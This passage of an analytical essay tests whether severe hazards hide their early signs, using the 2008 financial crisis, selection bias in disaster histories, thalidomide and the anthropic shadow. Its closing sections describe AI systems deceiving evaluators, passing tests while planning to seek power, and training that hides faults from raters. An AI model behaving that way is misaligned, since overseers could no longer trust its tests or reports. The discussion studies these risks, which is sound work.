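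Banks looked safe too. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, recorded no bank failures in 2005 or 2006, but 140 in 2009.

The wider economy had been calm for much longer. Economists call the period from the mid-1980s the Great Moderation because output and inflation became steadier. The name fits stock markets less well. *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) compared several periods since 1800 and found that average stock volatility across countries was highest between 1985 and 2006. Markets just before the crisis were calm compared with the preceding years, which banks' risk estimates mostly relied on.

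### How calm allows more borrowing

Suppose a bank must keep its value at risk below its equity:

2.33 × volatility × assets ≤ equity

Its maximum permitted leverage is therefore 1 ÷ (2.33 × volatility). The table applies this limit to a bank with $100 million of equity.

| | Volatility of 2% | Volatility of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Most assets the bank may hold | $2,146 million | $4,292 million |
| Leverage | about 21 | about 43 |
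| Loss if assets fall by 3% | $64 million | $129 million |
| Share of equity lost | 64% | 129% |

When volatility halves, the bank can double its assets without breaking the rule. A 3% fall in their value, which the bank would have survived before, would then bankrupt it.

If the lower estimate of volatility is correct, the bank has taken no extra risk, because its chance of losing all its equity is still 1%. When volatility is 2%, a 3% fall is one and a half standard deviations and happens about one time in 15. When volatility is 1%, the same fall is three standard deviations and happens about one time in 740. The danger comes from treating a quiet period as proof that large falls have become rare.

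It also comes from the bank having to sell assets when volatility rises again. If the more indebted bank loses 1% on its assets, its equity drops from $100 million to $57 million. If volatility returns to 2% at the same time, under the rule it can now hold only about $1.2 billion of assets, so it has to sell about $3 billion of the $4.2 billion it holds. One bank might find buyers, but if many banks follow similar rules, they will all be selling at once, and prices will fall further.

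Real banks follow more complicated rules, but Danielsson and colleagues cite earlier research that found financial institutions also increased their leverage during booms. One explanation is that their risk managers used volatility to decide how large a position was safe.

### The volatility paradox

Brunnermeier and Sannikov (2014), in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, built a mathematical model of an economy in which this kind of fragility develops even though nobody makes a mistake. It has two groups: "experts", who stand for banks and other specialist investors, and ordinary households. The model works as follows:

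1. Experts manage assets more productively than households do, so they borrow from households to buy them. They cannot raise new equity from outsiders and have to build it up from profits.
2. Experts would like to spend their profits. They save until they have enough equity to make a crisis acceptably unlikely, and then pay out the rest.
3. When the outside world becomes less risky, experts feel safe with less equity. They pay out more, and their leverage rises.
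4. In normal times, experts absorb small losses by paying themselves less. They don't need to sell anything, so asset prices stay steady.
5. After an unusually long run of losses, experts have to sell assets to households, who value them less. Prices fall, which reduces the equity of all the other experts and forces them to sell too.

The last step can multiply a small loss many times. If each round of selling causes another round φ times as large, the total loss is 1/(1 − φ) times the original. The loss doubles when φ is 0.5 and grows tenfold when φ is 0.9.

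Brunnermeier and Sannikov varied the outside risk, meaning risk that comes from outside the financial system, and calculated how the rest of the model changed. In this table, "crisis" means that experts have begun selling assets to households.

| Outside risk | Highest extra volatility in a crisis | Average time from normal conditions to a crisis | Share of time in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.64% | 24.2 | 14.2% |
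| 5% | 6.69% | 31.8 | 6.8% |
| 1% | 6.51% | 26.4 | 3.4% |
| 0.2% | 6.36% | 9.4 | 3.1% |
| 0.1% | 6.33% | 3.1 | 3.1% |

When outside risk falls from 10% to 0.1%, the worst volatility that the financial system adds in a crisis hardly changes. This is known as the volatility paradox. Lower outside risk does reduce the share of time in crisis at first, from 14% to about 3%. Below an outside risk of 1%, though, the improvement stops and crises begin much sooner.

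The model also explains why prices gave so little warning. In normal conditions the financial system adds no volatility, so price movements reflect only the outside risk. Somebody who watched only those movements could not tell how much equity experts had left or how far prices would fall if it ran out. They would learn more from leverage. The price of insurance against a market crash might also help, because investors in the model know a crisis is possible and pay extra for protection.

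Financial products that spread risk can make this worse. Before 2008, banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them, so that no single bank depended on a particular group of borrowers. In the model, sharing risk this way protects each expert from individual bad luck and makes borrowing cheaper. Experts respond by borrowing more, and the whole system becomes less stable.

When Brunnermeier and Sannikov made the experts in their model more cautious, the jump in volatility at the start of a crisis was still largest when outside risk was lowest. However, these experts borrowed less, and the economy was less likely to get stuck in a long slump. The model shows that calm can make an economy fragile, but its numbers depend on simple assumptions and are not estimates for any real country.

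### Two centuries of calm and crisis

Danielsson and colleagues looked for the paradox in historical records. They compared stock prices from 60 countries, some dating back to 1800, with the dates of 259 banking crises. This gave them about 3,700 observations, each covering one country in one year.

They first calculated each year's volatility from monthly stock returns. Since a normal level in one country or century might be unusual in another, they then estimated a slowly changing trend for each country, using only data from before the year in question. They tested whether a crisis was more likely after five years of volatility above or below that trend, allowing for differences in income, inflation, government debt and political institutions.

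Once Danielsson and colleagues made these allowances, long periods of unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not. They report that when volatility was 1% below its trend over five years, the probability of a crisis was 1.01% higher. They appear to mean percentage points, which would be a large effect, since a typical rich country has had a banking crisis only about once every 37 years. The effect was smaller for one or two years of calm (0.64% and 0.68%) and for ten (0.84%). They suggest that people need a few quiet years to become overconfident, and that after a decade the calm no longer seems unusual.

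As a warning sign, low volatility alone scored 76% at separating the years before a crisis from other years, on a scale where 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect.

They also tested the intermediate step, whether calm encourages borrowing. In more recent data from up to 37 countries, long calm periods were followed by unusually high lending and higher leverage at financial institutions. This is consistent with calm encouraging borrowing, but a common cause, such as general optimism, could have both steadied markets and loosened lending.

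The pattern does not hold everywhere. It was absent before the First World War, when few people owned stocks and most banks were partnerships. It was also absent in a sample of 24 mostly rich countries between 1967 and 2006. Danielsson and colleagues think this sample contained too few crises to reveal it. That is plausible, but it means the evidence depends on combining very different countries and periods.

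Calm markets that encourage borrowing are not always followed by a crisis. The Office of Financial Research, which monitors financial risk for the US government, reported in *The Volatility Paradox* (2017) that volatility was below its historical average for most types of asset and close to record lows for some. It also reported that some large investors were taking on more leverage in response. The United States had no banking crisis in the next three years.

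### Credit and house prices gave a clearer warning

Central banks collect figures on household and company debt, and these figures rose before 2008 while market volatility was low.

Borio and Lowe (2002) had already argued, in *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability*, that financial trouble usually follows a build-up "disguised by benign economic conditions". Both were economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks. They studied 38 crises in 34 countries between 1970 and 1999. Their main indicator was the credit gap, the amount by which private debt as a share of national income exceeds its trend. They calculated it using only the data that officials would have had at the time.

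Treating a gap of four percentage points as a warning identified 79% of crises within a year, but it also gave false alarms in about 18% of country-years without a crisis. Because crises are rare, only about one warning in seven would be right. In 1,000 country-years with 38 crises, roughly the rate in the sample, the indicator would correctly flag 30 crises and give about 173 false alarms.

Borio and Lowe cut false alarms to less than 5% of the time by also requiring stock prices to be at least 40% above trend, but this stricter test missed more crises. They would have preferred to use property prices, but few countries had long enough records. They also counted a warning as successful if it first appeared in the year of the crisis, when it might have been too late to help.

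Central bankers heard these concerns directly. Borio and William White presented *Whither monetary and financial stability?* (2004) at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2003. Two years later, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005) there. He argued that under some conditions the financial sector might expose economies to more turmoil than in the past, and proposed ways to reduce managers' incentives to take excessive risks.

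Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied the same day in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), defending what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", after the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan. The doctrine relied on private interest and technological change working together in a stable economy. Kohn saw stability as one of the conditions that made financial innovation beneficial, while Borio thought it could conceal a build-up of debt.

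### How often the warnings are right

After 2008, several officials who had managed the crisis said that nobody can reliably predict such events. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) tested that view with data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016.

"Predictable Financial Crises" placed a country in a "red zone" if its debt growth over the previous three years was in the top fifth of all observations and its asset price growth was in the top third. The paper calculated this separately for businesses, using stock prices, and for households, using house prices. The chance of a crisis within three years was about 7% in normal times and about 40% in the red zone.

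Neither sign predicted crises nearly as well alone. Rapid debt growth without rapid price growth raised the risk of crises much less, which may explain why earlier studies of credit found them hard to predict.

The next table shows how many of their warnings were right and how many crises they predicted. Each warning applies to one country in one year. The "yellow zone" is a looser test that includes debt growth in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds.

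| Warning | Number of warnings | Share with a crisis within three years | Share of crises caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 75 | 45% | 40% |
| Household red zone | 114 | 37% | 48% |
| Either red zone | 170 | 36% | 64% |
| Both red zones at once | 19 | 79% | 16% |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 20% | 82% |

An official who waited for both red zones before acting would usually be right but would miss five crises out of six. Acting on every yellow zone would catch most crises, but four out of five warnings would be false alarms. Greenwood and colleagues argue that early action is still worthwhile unless false alarms are extremely harmful compared with missed crises. Economic growth after false alarms was close to normal, which they take as a hint that the harm is small. But growth after the warnings doesn't show how much harm restricting lending each time would have done.

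The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. Greenwood and colleagues improved their estimates by adding the number of other countries in the red zone, because crises spread across borders. With that count included, the estimated chance of an American crisis within three years rose from 31% in 2002 to 51% in 2006. Germany had a crisis in 2008 without a boom of its own, and its estimated risk in 2007 was 37% because so many other countries were in the red zone.

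A warning system is easier to design when the date of the disaster is known. Greenwood and colleagues respond that they get similar results when they leave out the 2008 crisis or set the thresholds using only earlier data. They conclude that economists could have understood the danger better "if they had asked the right questions". Borio and Lowe's work, which used similar signs and appeared five years before the crisis, supports this conclusion.

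Even so, the warning would have been hard to act on. An official who tried to restrict mortgages in 2002 would then have seen house prices rise for about five years while few banks failed. Judged by the estimates of the time, the official would probably have been wrong.

### How far the borrowing hid its own danger

There is fairly good evidence that calm markets encouraged borrowing, but it is harder to show that borrowing also kept markets calm. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, extra leverage does not change how steady prices are in normal times.

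Mortgage defaults are a clearer example of a warning sign that weakened as the danger grew. While house prices are rising and loans are easy to get, a family that cannot make its payments can refinance or sell the house for more than it owes. So few borrowers default, and lenders may conclude that their loans are sound. They lend more, which pushes house prices up further and keeps defaults low. When prices stop rising, many weak loans fail together.

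The 2008 crisis therefore fits two of the three causal patterns that could support premise 2. Low volatility allowed the hazard to grow, and the growth of lending suppressed one of its own signs. It is the closest historical case here to the process that the argument about AI depends on, in which something like training might lower the error signals developers rely on.

But the growth of lending made other signs stronger. In Borio and Lowe's data, larger credit gaps were more reliable warnings. With a threshold of three percentage points, the rate of false alarms was 29% of the rate of correct warnings, and that ratio fell to 18% when the threshold was ten points. Borio and Lowe were measuring the same debt that made the system fragile, so a larger build-up was easier to distinguish from ordinary variation.

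Premise 1 is therefore true of the 2008 crisis only for people who judged risk by volatility, defaults and bank failures. In late 2006 the VIX was around 11, a sign of unusual calm. But Greenwood and colleagues later estimated that the United States had about an even chance at that time of a financial crisis within three years.

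## Why a list of disasters cannot show how common the pattern is

Asbestos, leaded gasoline, CFCs and the debts behind the 2008 crisis became standard examples because they did great harm and people responded late. Examples chosen for those reasons will tend to fit premise 1, that the most dangerous hazards were the least visible until late, even if the premise is false of hazards in general. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the way we come across cases is related to what we are studying.

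### How the distortion works

Suppose a country faces 100 severe hazards and 100 mild ones, and half of each group are hidden, so severity and visibility are unrelated. People stop 45 of the 50 visible severe hazards early, and none of the 50 hidden severe ones.

| Severe hazards | Number | Stopped early | Disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Visible | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 55 |

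A historian who studies the 55 disasters will find that 50 of them, or 91%, were hidden. The list leaves out the mild hazards, so the historian cannot see that these were hidden just as often as the severe ones.

The list would look much the same if severe hazards were easier to notice than mild ones. Suppose only 20 of the 100 severe hazards were hidden, and people missed 8 of the 80 visible ones. There would be 28 disasters, and 20 of them (71%) would have been hidden. The historian would still find plenty of support for Premise 1, even though it would be false.

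In general, if a fraction *h* of severe hazards are hidden and people stop a fraction *s* of the visible ones, then

hidden share of disasters = h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − s))

A historian knows only what share of disasters came from hazards that stayed hidden until late. A share of 91% could mean that half of severe hazards are hidden and people stop 90% of the rest, or that 91% are hidden and people stop none. Telling these apart requires knowing how many severe hazards people stopped early, but few histories cover disasters that were prevented.

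The European Environment Agency describes most of the cases in its two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* as "false negatives", in which early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. A collection of cases selected because people ignored the warnings can't show how often people ignore warnings.

### Severe hazards that people caught early

Hendrycks and his co-authors include the sedative thalidomide in their list of hazards, which fits what happened in Europe. The drug went on sale in West Germany in October 1957, and doctors in many countries prescribed it for morning sickness. According to Geraghty (2001), in *Protecting the Public*, the first child it harmed was born on December 25, 1956, before the drug was on general sale. But a German pediatrician did not find until November 1961 that half the mothers of deformed children had taken it in early pregnancy. About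 10,000 affected children had been born worldwide by the time countries withdrew the drug, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*.

The United States caught the thalidomide hazard early. Frances Kelsey joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1960, and the application to sell thalidomide was her first assignment. She rejected it repeatedly because the company had sent testimonials instead of clinical evidence. She also remembered a 1942 experiment in which pregnant rabbits broke down the malaria drug quinine more slowly than other adult rabbits, and their embryos could not break it down at all. Then she read a letter in a British medical journal from a doctor whose patients had developed pain in their limbs after taking thalidomide for a long time. The company complained to her superiors, but withdrew its application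 in March 1962. The drug never went on the American market, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*.

Kelsey blocked thalidomide without knowing that it caused birth defects. Routine tests on rodents had found it non-toxic, according to *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy*. She could block it because the law required companies to provide evidence of safety before they sold a drug. People can therefore stop some hidden hazards, which the example above assumed they could not. Allowing for this barely changes the result. If people stopped one in ten of the hidden hazards, there would be 45 hidden disasters and 5 visible ones, so 90% of the disasters would be hidden.

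The birth defects were fairly easy to trace to thalidomide. Many of the children had phocomelia, in which the hands or feet grow almost directly from the trunk. The O'Neill Institute at Georgetown University estimates that perhaps a dozen children a year are born with the hereditary form, so thousands of cases could hardly be a coincidence. The harm also appeared within months of exposure. If thalidomide had caused a common condition in middle age, doctors might have taken decades to suspect the drug.

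The United States did not entirely escape the thalidomide disaster. While the application was pending, the company gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for use in trials. The doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant, and 17 of those women later reported having deformed infants, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The true number may be much higher. US Thalidomide Survivors (2023) represents about a hundred people whose mothers probably took the drug, and Scientific American's *Wonder Drug Explores Thalidomide's Secret History and Harms in the U.S* reports that the writer Jennifer Vanderbes found at least ten times as many victims as earlier counts. People may have searched less carefully for American victims because they believed the country had avoided the disaster.

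Other hazards never arrive, for reasons that have little to do with the warnings. Around 1970 several countries were planning large fleets of supersonic airliners that would fly in the stratosphere. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston warned that nitrogen oxides from their exhaust could destroy much of the ozone layer. The US Congress had already stopped funding the American airliner that spring, largely because of its cost and noise, and British and French airlines eventually flew only 14 Concordes. Since the fleets never flew, chemists could only calculate how much harm they would have done, and the estimates changed repeatedly as chemists learned more about the reactions. To decide whether the fleets belong on a list of severe hazards, a historian would have to choose among those estimates.

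Some hazards are dealt with so uneventfully that people forget them. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat against botulism, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. American regulators required bacon makers to use less nitrite and to add a chemical that blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the compounds. Hansen and Tickner describe this case in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* only because critics had called the concern about nitrites a baseless scare.

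### Alarms that proved mistaken

Every early warning in a history of disasters turned out to be right. Lucy Deane's 1898 report on asbestos dust looks clearly right today, but officials at the time also received warnings of harms that never happened, and they did not know which warnings would prove correct.

The European Environment Agency tried to find cases of needless precaution. For its 2001 volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples and received none that they considered suitable. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they used reviews by international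 bodies where these existed, then national reviews, and otherwise journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

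One of the four false positives began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of swine flu and one died. The virus resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and until then every new strain of flu had led to a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine before the program ended, and some of them died as a result. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given the evidence at the time.

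The other three did less damage. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but most scientists now think it does not do so in humans. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned as severely as the year before, but it did not. The FDA was also slow to let companies use radiation to kill germs in food.

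Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. The Scientific Alliance, a British advocacy group, disputed this in a commentary on the Cambridge Network website. It objected that the definition left out every scare that did not lead to regulation, and that "high confidence" was the reviewers' own subjective judgment. It also thought they were wrong to treat the risks of genetically modified crops as unsettled. (It made the same complaint about the MMR vaccine, but the review had listed that as an alarm without regulation and reported that large studies found no link to autism.)

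The count depends heavily on the definition of a mistake. Counting every unregulated alarm and every undecided case as a mistake would give 47 of the 88 cases instead of four. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

A bigger problem is how the cases were chosen. Most of the 88 came from a few authors who were looking for overreactions, while the agency's editors chose their false negatives by looking for warnings that people ignored. Neither set of cases is a fair sample of warnings, so comparing them cannot show which mistake is more common.

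False alarms give premise 1 a little support, because their signs were strong and the danger was small. For example, the deaths at Fort Dix and in 1918 made swine flu far more conspicuous than lead in the air ever was. How much support false alarms give depends on how common they are, which we can't learn from the 88 cases.

### Hazards that nobody has noticed yet

Records also leave out hazards that are still hidden. A list of disasters drawn up in 1950 would not have included leaded gasoline or CFCs. The European Environment Agency's 2013 summary puts the number of chemicals in commercial use at 100,000, and some of them may be doing harm that nobody has traced.

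This omission makes hidden hazards look rarer than they are. In the first example, suppose that nobody has yet noticed 20 of the 50 hidden severe hazards. A historian who has found every known severe hazard, including the 45 that people stopped, will count 30 hidden and 50 visible, and will conclude that 38% of severe hazards are hidden. The true figure is 50%. Adding the stopped hazards to the list therefore corrects one error but leaves another, which runs in the opposite direction and which nobody can measure directly.

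### Catastrophes that would leave no observers

If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to list it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates of the worst natural risks are therefore too low when they rely on the historical record. The paper defines the "anthropic shadow" as the part of possible history that we could not observe because it is incompatible with our existence. For example, nobody could find the crater of a 100-kilometer asteroid that struck Earth in the last million years, however often such asteroids strike planets like ours.

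Their simplest calculation uses two probabilities. *P* is the chance that a catastrophe, such as a giant volcanic eruption, occurs in a given period. *Q* is the chance that humanity survives it. Take P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth:

- 500 have no eruption, and all of them still have people at the end.
- 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of them.

Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of an eruption, and an eruption leaves survivors only 10% of the time. On average, 500 planets have no eruption and 50 survive one, so only 50 of the 550 planets that still have people, about 9%, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who estimated the chance of an eruption from these records would understate it by a factor of 5.5. In general, the factor is (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*, where *P* is the chance of an eruption and *Q* is the chance that people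 survive it. The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that we can learn nothing reliable from history about events that would certainly have killed everyone.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, made a similar argument about events that could destroy the planet or the observable universe. They looked for an upper bound on how often such events happen, without using Earth's survival as evidence.

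Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The calculation starts from a known *P* and works out what survivors will see, whereas real people have to estimate *P* from what they see. Their own survival is also evidence, because long survival is more likely if eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this evidence exactly cancels the bias in the record.

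To see the cancellation in a small example, suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11, people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, and they look back on 11 periods with exactly one eruption.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
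| One eruption, given that they survived | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

The middle row is the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a record with one eruption in 11 periods is evidence for the higher rate, but survival itself is much stronger evidence for the lower one. The combined odds of 72 to 1 are the same as people would get by ignoring survival and treating the eruptions like heads in a series of coin tosses. The survival factor *Q* drops out because the chance of surviving the one eruption was 10% whichever rate is correct.

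Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She could have seen Earth destroyed, so no anthropic shadow affects her estimate. But she and an observer on Earth have read the same geological record, and Thomas sees no reason for them to reach different conclusions about volcanoes.

Part of the dispute concerns how people should reason about their own existence. A forum post, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too*, applies two standard theories of this to the Cold War. It supposes that humanity's chance of surviving was equally likely to have been 1% or 90%. On both theories, our survival favors the 90% figure by 90 to 1. One commenter replied that an anthropic shadow can still arise if there are many inhabited planets and people think of themselves as random members of a narrow group, such as everyone who lives after the invention of nuclear weapons. But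 the commenter called that choice of group "very strange" and did not accept the shadow argument overall.

Thomas has the better argument for hazards like volcanoes and asteroids, whose rate has stayed roughly constant over a long record. A new technology has no such record, and Thomas notes that for catastrophes of a novel kind "we don't have much to go on". Even if Ćirković and his co-authors were right, their argument would concern how often fatal catastrophes happen. It would not show whether these catastrophes give early signs, because the anthropic shadow hides those that do along with those that don't. Nobody has ever recorded the lead-up to a human extinction, so no list of past disasters can show what the warnings would look like.

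### What the cases establish, and what would give a frequency

One example is enough to prove that something can happen, however the example was chosen. Asbestos shows that latency can hide a cancer for decades, and leaded gasoline shows that a pollutant can spread so widely that researchers have no unexposed people left for comparison. CFCs show that a model can miss the most important reaction, and the years before 2008 show that rising house prices can hold down defaults on bad loans.

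Comparisons within a case are also less vulnerable to selection bias. Merewether and Price found that heavier exposure to asbestos dust scarred the lungs sooner, and asbestos becoming famous later does not affect that finding. The finding bears directly on premise 2, which is about whether severity weakens the signs.

Estimating how often severe hazards are hidden requires a sample of hazards chosen without regard to whether they were hidden. In Thomas's example, a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet. Their long lives are weak evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found some 100-year-olds whether or not the diet helped. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random from those who ate the diet, and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence that it helped.

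A study of hazards would likewise have to choose its cases before anyone knew how they turned out. It could work as follows:

1. Take a complete register from a past date, such as every drug that companies applied to sell in the 1960s, and draw a random sample. Starting with applications would include drugs that regulators refused, as Kelsey did with thalidomide.
2. Follow each product for longer than the longest latency of interest. To catch another asbestos, that means at least 40 years.
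3. Estimate severity from the harm each product does at a given exposure, not from the number of its victims.
4. Have reviewers who do not know the outcome rate how visible the danger was, using only documents from the product's early years.
5. Compare the share of hidden hazards among the severe and the mild ones.

Among the sources on delayed detection, the Onakpoya study of 462 withdrawn drugs comes closest to showing how common the pattern is. But it includes only withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out drugs that regulators stopped in advance and drugs whose harm is still unknown.

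A proper sample would have to be large. Suppose that 70% of severe hazards are hidden but only 50% of mild ones are. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 93 hazards of each kind. If one product in a hundred is severely hazardous, they would have to examine about 9,300 products to find 93 severe hazards.

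## Whether harder alignment problems give fewer early signs

Premise 3, that harder alignment problems give fewer early signs than easier ones, needs an argument about AI itself, because even a perfect sample of past drugs and chemicals would not show how AI systems behave. Whether the premise is true depends partly on what "hard" means, and people who discuss alignment use the word in at least three ways.

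### What "hard" can mean

"Hard" often means that a problem takes a lot of work. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compared possible levels of alignment difficulty to building a steam engine, flying to the Moon and settling P versus NP, a notoriously difficult question in computer science. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) discusses this comparison and surveys the field's progress.

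A problem can take enormous work to solve and still be easy to notice. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) lists robustness against hostile users among the challenges that nobody has fully solved. When someone finds a prompt that makes a model break its rules, the failure is obvious, but preventing the next one is difficult. If "hard" means laborious, premise 3 is not generally true.

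"Hard" can also describe a problem that appears only in more capable systems. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warns that some problems might arise only once AI systems can understand their place in the world, deceive people or develop strategies that humans do not understand. Weaker systems might show no sign of such a problem, but it could be obvious as soon as a capable enough system exists.

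Finally, "hard" can mean difficult to detect, which makes premise 3 true by definition but uninformative.

It is easy to confuse different meanings of "hard". Someone who expects alignment to take as much work as the Moon landings might hear that hard alignment problems stay hidden and conclude that this one will too. That follows only if problems that take a lot of work also tend to stay hidden, which would need evidence.

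### A scale with the answer built in

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a 2023 forum post, turns Olah's comparison into a detailed scale. It defines difficulty as the complexity and effort needed to align a system, but ranks the levels according to which technique would be enough.

| Level | What would be enough to align very capable systems | Where problems would still show |
|---|---|---|
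| 1–3 | Ordinary training, human ratings, or ratings by another AI | In ordinary behavior |
| 4–5 | AI tools that help people supervise work they cannot check alone | In behavior, but only under better-than-human supervision |
| 6 | Tools that inspect a system's internal processes | Inside the system |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems | In experiments that provoke them |
| 8 | A theory worked out in advance | Nowhere that leaves time to respond |
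| 9 | A replacement for today's deep learning | Not specified |
| 10 | Nothing | Not specified |

According to the post, beyond level 3, a system that understands its situation and gets perfect ratings from people has probably learned to produce what they want to see rather than to do what they intended. Its good behavior is therefore no longer evidence of alignment.

Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that a system would pass its tests 95% of the time if alignment is easy. If the system would pass only 30% of the time when alignment is hard, a pass lowers the probability of the hard case from 50% to 24%. If it would pass 90% of the time when alignment is hard, because it is good at looking aligned, a pass lowers that probability only to 49%.

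Each stage from level 4 to level 8 removes a way of detecting the problem. Premise 3 holds across those levels because the post arranges them that way, so the scale isn't evidence for the premise. Whether real alignment problems fit those levels is a separate question. A higher level also doesn't necessarily mean more work. The post ranks inspecting systems above supervising them, but according to the post, research on inspection might turn out to be much easier.

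Premise 3 fits the hardest end of the scale less well. If every system built with deep learning were impossible to align, some might fail early and in obvious ways.

Anthropic similarly said that its most pessimistic scenarios, in which nobody can control a system more capable than humans, might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. It said the indications "may be sudden and hard to spot", but it expected the failure of its own safety techniques to be one useful sign.

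### Problems that only capable systems can show

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a reason in 2022 to expect few early signs of the most worrying misbehavior. A system needs some understanding of itself, people, and the difference between a test and real use before it can act well in tests while planning to seek power after release. Carlsmith did not count false statements by GPT-3, a 2020 language model, as an early sign of such misbehavior.

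Carlsmith still expected weaker systems to show crude versions of the problem, like the lies children tell that adults easily spot. Weaker systems are also worse at predicting when they will get caught. As systems improve, they should get caught less often, whether or not anyone has made them better aligned. People might then conclude that the earlier problem came from a lack of intelligence and has gone away.

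How long the crude versions last depends on the gap between two thresholds and how fast capabilities improve. Suppose that systems start seeking power at a capability score of 50 and can hide it from a score of 60. Developers have a year to notice if scores rise by 10 points a year, but only three months if they rise by 40. Carlsmith thought the two thresholds might be close together, because a system needs similar awareness to see that power would be useful and that getting caught would be bad for it. If the thresholds coincide, there are no crude versions to notice, even if progress is slow.

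This argument supports premise 3 if "hard" problems are those that appear only in capable systems. It gives no reason to think the gap between the thresholds is narrower for problems that take more work to fix.

### How training can hide faults

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes how faults can become hidden without any planning by the AI. In Wentworth's example, a software executive worried about errors starts paying developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Developers can earn the money either by fixing faults or by making the program fail silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before and undetected faults accumulate.

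Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method, has the same effect. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more of the kinds they rate highly. This removes some faults but also favors any fault that people regularly overlook. It can happen even with a model too weak to deceive anyone.

Suppose a model has 100 faults, and its raters can see 80 of them. Training removes 60 of the visible faults, changes 10 into a form that the raters miss, and leaves 10 unchanged.

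| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Visible faults | 80 | 10 |
| Hidden faults | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |
| Hidden share | 20% | 75% |

The model has 60% fewer faults, but its developers see 88% fewer, and three-quarters of the remaining faults are now hidden from them.

Results are even harder to interpret when a model can deceive. In *AI safety seems hard to measure*, Karnofsky imagines researchers who change how they train a deceptive system and then catch it deceiving them less often. They may have made it more honest, better at deception, or better at judging when it would get caught. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while testers caught many of his rivals using banned drugs. Investigators exposed Armstrong's elaborate doping program more than five years after the last of his seven Tour de France wins.

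The same doubt applies to good news about current models. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reports that models have become more aligned by several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. One critic replied that companies keep training against any misalignment they observe, so their models will come to look aligned whether or not they are. A defender of the post agreed that observed and actual alignment differ, but argued that monitoring and tests are good enough to limit the difference.

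Wentworth's mechanism explains why the faults left after training are less visible than the original ones, but it does not show that being harder makes them less visible. Only the faults that survive because nobody saw them fit premise 3, and others survive because nobody knew how to remove them.

### Whether trial and error must fail

A reader objected that Wentworth's division between worlds where trial and error works and worlds where it fails leaves out the cases in between. Methods such as RLHF fix some problems and hide others, so trial and error can work to varying degrees, and a little more research might make it good enough.

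Wentworth answered that such middle cases are rare. Companies already train away the faults customers complain about, so safety researchers who help them would change the outcome only in a narrow range of cases. Wentworth also put the chance that trial and error alone will fail at close to 100%. The reader pointed out that this means Wentworth expects only one of the two kinds of world.

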